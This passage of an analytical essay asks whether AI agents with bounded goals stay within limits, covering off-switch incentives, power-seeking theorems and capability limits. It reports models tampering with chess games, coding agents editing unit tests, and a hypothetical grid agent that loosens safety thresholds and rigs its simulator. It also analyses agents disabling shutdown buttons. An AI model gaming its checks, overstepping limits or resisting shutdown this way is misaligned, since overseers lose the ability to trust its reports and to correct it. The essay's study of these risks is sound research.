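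The models lost reward by doing this, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the tests so that the desired behaviour also earned the most reward. That rules out the usual explanation, that the agent was optimising a flawed proxy. They suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own earlier moves, since a language model predicts how a text continues and those moves were part of the text. After 15, 20, 25 and 30, the obvious next number is 35, whatever the target is. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, which they could have learned in training. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

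Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for failures by hand and did not report how often each kind occurred. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the failure rate of current models is an open question. Still, the models handled a single target well in these tests, so they probably understood what a target was.

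## Whether a bounded goal limits what an agent will do

The language models that overshot their targets lost reward by doing so. An agent that pursued the same reward more skilfully would have stopped at the target, and some researchers conclude that a bounded goal keeps even a very capable agent within bounds. Their reasoning, the restraint argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Extreme measures, such as seizing extra resources or disabling an off switch, pay only when there is always more reward to gain.
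2. An agent can fully meet a bounded goal, and then has nothing more to gain.
3. An agent with a bounded goal will therefore stop at ordinary measures.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, defended a version of this in a 2019 public exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell had argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the robot has brought the coffee, and its owner can then turn it off. He added that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun on the subject, agreed with most of this. Pihlakas similarly argues that homeostatic goals weaken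 the incentive for extreme actions.

The argument can be made exact. Let $M$ be the most that an agent can earn. Suppose ordinary measures earn at least $M - \varepsilon$ on average, so that $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible shortfall, and suppose the objective charges at least $c$ for any extreme measure. Then, whenever $c > \varepsilon$,

$$V_{\text{extreme}} \;\le\; M - c \;<\; M - \varepsilon \;\le\; V_{\text{ordinary}},$$

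where $V$ is the average total reward. The best policy then uses no extreme measures, however effective they are. An open-ended objective with no upper limit has no $M$, so a large enough gain could outweigh any fixed charge.

This version of the argument is valid, but it assumes that the shortfall is small and that a penalty applies to the measures people worry about, and a bounded reward does not guarantee either condition.

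### The last fraction of a per cent

Soares (2017) argues in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that a modest goal can become open-ended when an agent maximises its *expected* score. His example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom will not stop. In Soares's version, the broom runs a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and that picks actions with a high expected score. Adding a bucket to a full cauldron earns nothing, but the broom cannot be certain that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the broom puts the chance that the cauldron is full at 99.9 per cent and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise that chance.

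For example, suppose the chance of success starts at 0.99, and each round of precautions cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was.

| Rounds of precautions | Chance that the cauldron is full | Gain from the last round | Score if each round costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9979 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99699 |

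If effort carries no penalty, every round is a gain and the broom never stops. With a penalty of 0.001 per round, it stops after one. A broom that earned 1 for every bucket would keep going despite the same penalty, since each bucket would still bring in 0.999. The maximum therefore restrains the broom, but only when effort carries a penalty. The size of the penalty also matters. In Metoyer's grid tasks, a penalty of 0.01 for pressing the reset button hardly helped, while one of 0.1 restored the task.

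A penalty for effort limits how hard the broom works, but not necessarily how much harm it does. Soares points out that the score leaves out other things Mickey cares about. If the broom can protect the cauldron by locking Mickey out of the workshop, and turning a key takes less effort than carrying a bucket, the broom receives a smaller penalty for locking him out.

Russell's coffee example, which LeCun was answering, has the same structure. In a simple simulated world, a robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell observed that under the best policy, the robot presses the button. If the chance of being switched off is 1 in 1,000, pressing the button raises the chance of success from 0.999 to 1.

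This conclusion holds only if pressing the button has no drawbacks, including delay. If pressing it delays the coffee by one step and the discount factor is 0.99, the delay reduces the coffee's value by 1 per cent to remove a risk of 0.1 per cent, so the best policy is to leave the human alone. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the best policy is to press the button. Zador also objected that people might retaliate against a robot that attacks them. Russell answered that pressing the button was optimal in the example as defined. Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of harming anyone, and Russell replied that designers want to prevent that as well.

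By the end of the exchange, the disagreement had moved from whether the goal had a maximum to how well designers could specify it. LeCun and Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, held that designers would include safeguards in the objective and could add more as problems appeared. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and building it into the machine. In terms of the inequality, they disagreed about whether designers can make $c$ large for every harmful measure, including ones nobody has thought of.

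### Goals that must stay true

LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is correct for a task that ends, but a thermostat has to keep the room warm indefinitely. Suppose the thermostat earns a reward of 1 for every step the temperature is inside the comfort band, and at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone switches it off for good.

| Discount factor | Return with the risk | Return without it | Gain from removing the risk |
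|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The thermostat already earns the maximum reward at every step, but it has far more reason to guard its switch than the coffee robot does, because it risks all its future reward. The coffee robot risks only one cup of coffee and could gain only 0.001 by guarding its switch.

The size of this incentive depends on the reward the agent receives after someone switches it off. The squared-error heater receives 0 per step at 20 degrees, so it loses nothing if switching it off ends the episode, but up to 225 per step if scoring continues while the room cools towards 5 degrees. A designer might therefore try to give the agent as much reward for being switched off as for succeeding.

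Soares describes the obstacles to adding a suspend button. Suppose pressing the button changes a broom's goal from "fill the cauldron" to "be suspended", and each goal is worth 1. If the broom can fill the cauldron with probability 0.9 and suspend itself with certainty, its expected score rises by 0.1 if it gets someone to press the button. A designer could adjust the score so that the broom's expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the button, which removes its reason to influence the decision. But this adjusted objective is equivalent to one that assigns zero probability to the button being pressed, so the broom would accept a software update that deleted the button's code. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that left the decision to the operator, gave the system no incentive to influence it, and gave the system a reason to keep the button working.

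### What the power-seeking theorems show

The coffee robot is one invented case. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how common such incentives are across all possible rewards. They assume an environment with finitely many states, a reward that depends only on the state, and an agent that follows an optimal policy. They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

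$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return available from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and the average is over many reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

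Turner and colleagues prove theorems about what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by counting the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among the states. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and one state earns 1 while the rest earn 0. The 1 can be assigned to any of the ten states, and in nine of those cases the best policy avoids "off". More generally, they prove that for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, at least as many arrangements favour avoiding a given permanent state as favour settling in it, provided the agent has somewhere else to settle.

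The theorem applies to rewards of 0 and 1 as it does to any others, so a reward function with a maximum is not exempt. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a different framework with finitely many outcomes and notes that every utility function in it is bounded and can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

What does make a difference is how many states count as success. In the ten-state example, the count changes as follows.

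| States that earn 1 | Arrangements in which "off" is worse than some other state | Arrangements in which no state beats "off" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 10% | 90% |

All three rewards have the same maximum, and the theorem holds for all three. But when nine states in ten are good enough, the agent seldom has a reason to avoid "off". A goal that most states satisfy therefore weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown, although it usually leaves the agent indifferent to shutdown rather than in favour of it.

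Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that such counts reveal little about any particular agent, since nobody chooses an agent's values by shuffling them among outcomes. For example, someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not come close to having those values swapped. Thorstad also imagines adding a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where an agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can easily make agents harmless by adding such states, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

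A further objection is that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking power over people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and write that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers others. Tarsney sees some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that it often does not predict what an agent will do, because nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, a key to the library and a key to the kitchen give different powers, and neither gives more power overall. Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

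The theorems show that an agent can have reason to keep its options open even when its reward has a maximum, but they do not establish that an agent with a particular bounded reward will resist shutdown.

### A fixed objective in an unfamiliar world

The power-seeking theorems leave open how much harm an agent would do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address this directly. They ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. Their main theorem has four conditions:

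- The agent's reward depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.
- The designer fixes this reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1, and is statistically independent of the true reward for every other outcome and of which outcomes are possible.
- Any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable.

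The proof does not strictly assume the fourth condition, but the result is strong because of it. Technically, a "catastrophe" is a result below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best that an agent could do knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor is useless, but it does little damage. The much lower baseline is the result when a very capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward.

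Let $I$ be the number of bits of information that the agent's reward carries about the true reward. To reach the threshold $V^\dagger$, the designer needs

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{v} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\right],$$

where $p$ is the highest chance that any single outcome has of being attainable. In general $v$ is the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation, but in the simplest case in the paper, where every outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), it can be just the share of outcomes that are safe.

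Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the threshold is 0.5. The bracketed term is then about 4 bits, so the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy. If only one outcome in $10^{15}$ is attainable, the requirement rises to about 500 terabytes.

The requirement grows because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The outcomes that the reward ranks highest are probably impossible, so the agent goes down the list until it reaches one it can achieve, perhaps a million places down. For that outcome to be safe, the designer must have ranked about a million outcomes correctly.

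A bounded objective is no protection here. In the simplest case, the true reward is either 0 or 1. For technical reasons, Marklund and colleagues also assume that the agent's reward has a highest-ranked outcome, then a second-highest, and so on. The theorem therefore applies only to objectives with a best outcome, the kind that the restraint argument treats as safe. The reward depends only on outcomes, so it includes no separate penalty for extreme actions.

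One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing periodic simulation tests. The goal is bounded because the agent can meet it completely by having no outages and passing every test. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The agent earns the maximum reward while the risk of a serious blackout grows.

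The independence condition is the most doubtful. Under it, an agent that learns that one flooded city is bad learns nothing about any other flooded city. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that the requirement stays large if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also does not cover a system that stops learning after training and no longer explicitly maximises a reward, which describes most controllers in tokamaks and robots.

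Their remedy is to limit the agent's capability. One way is to reward it for staying close to a default mixture of policies $P_0$. The agent picks its policy at random from the mixture $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat r\,] - D(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is its reward, $D$ measures how far $P$ has moved from the default, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer supplies, some reward and some value of $\lambda$ do better than the default. The proof requires that some of the default policies turn out better than others, and it does not tell a designer which $\lambda$ to choose. They call the result Goldilocks' law, because too much capability leads to catastrophe and too little achieves nothing.

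In this setting, a bounded reward limits behaviour. The solution gives each policy $\pi$ a probability proportional to $P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(\pi)}$, where $P_0(\pi)$ is the policy's default probability and $\hat r(\pi)$ is its average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can become more than $e^\lambda$ times as likely as it was by default. With $\lambda = 3$, a disastrous policy that had a one in a million chance by default has a chance of at most about 20 in a million. A quantilizer gives the same kind of guarantee. If the reward had no upper limit, a high enough score could make the disastrous policy almost certain.

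### Agents that could have finished

Winning a chess game is clearly a finite goal, yet Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, found that language models asked to beat a chess engine sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it. Marklund and colleagues point to recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests (small checks that a program either passes or fails) to improve their benchmark scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation had gone well beyond the limits of their task.

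These cases show that the conclusion of the restraint argument does not hold as a general rule, but they do not contradict the version with $\varepsilon$ and $c$. A language model has little chance of beating a strong chess engine by ordinary play, so the shortfall is nearly the whole reward, and a moderate penalty would not deter cheating. The cases also do not show how bounded goals compare with open-ended ones, since nobody asked the same models to win by as much as possible.

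A language model's behaviour depends on the rewards it received in training as well as on instructions in its input, such as "win this game". If developers rewarded it for passing tests by any available means, it may have learned habits that it applies to any new goal, bounded or not.

### Narrow machines

Go programs and plasma controllers have rewards with a maximum, and none of them has disabled an off switch. This seems to be only weak evidence for the restraint argument, because they work in conditions where few extreme measures are possible, whatever the reward.

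A Go program's only actions are to place a stone on one of 361 points or pass. The controller on the TCV tokamak can only set coil voltages. Neither has an action for editing its own score, contacting its operators or accessing another computer.

*Observations.* The TCV controller receives magnetic measurements and its targets. An operator walking towards the off switch does not appear in any of them.

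The simulator models a plasma and a set of coils. It doesn't model people or files, so training never rewards the controller for influencing people or altering files.

A discharge ends within seconds, and discounting in training gave almost no weight to rewards more than 46 milliseconds ahead. The agent would therefore have earned no reward from a plan to gain control now and benefit next week.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a related explanation for why the reinforcement learning agents of its time were harmless. It extends the power-seeking results from optimal agents to any decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing its reward can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards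 they consider, so switching between those rewards cannot send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores the whole level is much easier to retarget. On this account, agents were safe because they could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist their designers, rather than because their rewards gave them no reason to resist.

Soares's example of an evolved circuit shows what can happen when a simple program has a wider world to act on. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm used the circuit tracks as a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from the test equipment and played it back, and it left the chip's capacitor unused. In a simulation without radio waves, the same algorithm might have produced an ordinary oscillator.

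Agents with open-ended rewards provide the missing comparison. In the table, an agent counts as staying within bounds if it acted only on the task, even in odd ways, and not on the test, its scoring or the people running it.

| | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal with a maximum | Go programs and TCV plasma controllers stayed within bounds | Language models at chess sometimes tampered with the game |
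| Open-ended goal | Half-Cheetah ran on its back, and the DIII-D controller kept raising the pressure, but both stayed within bounds | The kernel search by Qu and colleagues found ways to score without doing the computation |

In these examples, the setting predicts whether an agent stayed within bounds, and the type of goal does not. The comparison is rough because the agents in the wide settings were also far more capable and had been trained very differently.

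The effects of the reward and the narrow setting are easy to separate in a Go program. If the program is rewarded for points instead of for winning, it will gamble for bigger wins, but it will still only place stones. The narrow setting is the only reason it doesn't interfere with the scoring or the off switch. The reward determines how it uses the moves it has, including whether it accepts a half-point win. Similarly, each of the two heaters can only set its own power, and its reward determines whether it settles at a low setting or stays on full.

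So the reward affects how much of the available power an agent uses, at least when the agent can reach its target. When Choi and colleagues gave their simulated plasma controller targets it could not meet, the controller often ended with both the current and the heating at their upper limits.

### An experiment to tell them apart

Existing machines do not show how much a bounded reward would restrain an agent in a wide setting, because designers rarely change the reward and the setting separately. Metoyer's comparison of agents with and without the reset button changed only the setting. A fuller experiment would also compare capped and open-ended rewards in each setting.

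Suppose two simulated robots each make one trip carrying ten cups, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping the whole load. One earns a tenth of a point per cup delivered, up to ten cups, and the other earns the same amount per cup with no limit. Either robot can also take someone else's trolley, which carries a second load of ten cups with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of a spill. The trolley adds about 0.001 to the first robot's expected reward, because the second load helps only if the first is dropped, and 0.999 to the second robot's. Whether each robot's best policy includes taking the trolley depends on the penalty for taking it.

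| Charge for taking the trolley | Ten cups are enough | Every cup counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes it | Takes it |
| 0.01 | Leaves it | Takes it |
| 1 | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| No trolley available | Cannot take it | Cannot take it |

If trained robots behave as predicted in the second row, the limit on the reward restrains them when the setting does not. If both kinds take the trolley equally often at a charge of 0.01, the limit does not restrain them, and robots avoid taking other people's trolleys only in settings that have none. The researchers would have to train the robots and watch them, because Metoyer's agents behaved very differently from the best policy for their reward. They would also have to check that each robot can deliver its cups when there is no trolley.

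The restraint argument is weaker when ordinary measures often fail or when the task repeats. If the chance of dropping a load rises to one half, the trolley adds 0.25 for the robot that needs only ten cups, and its best policy takes the trolley at a charge of 0.01. This resembles the chess case, in which ordinary measures usually fail. If the robot has to deliver ten cups every hour for a year, and taking the trolley once secures it for the whole year, the small gains from having it add up to about 9 points without discounting, and the robot takes it even at a charge of 1.

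The same design would work with language models. Researchers could ask one copy of a model to win a game and another to win by as many points as possible, and test each copy both with only the legal moves and with wider access to the computer. They would also need to vary the opponent's strength, because a model that can easily win by playing fairly has much less to gain from cheating.
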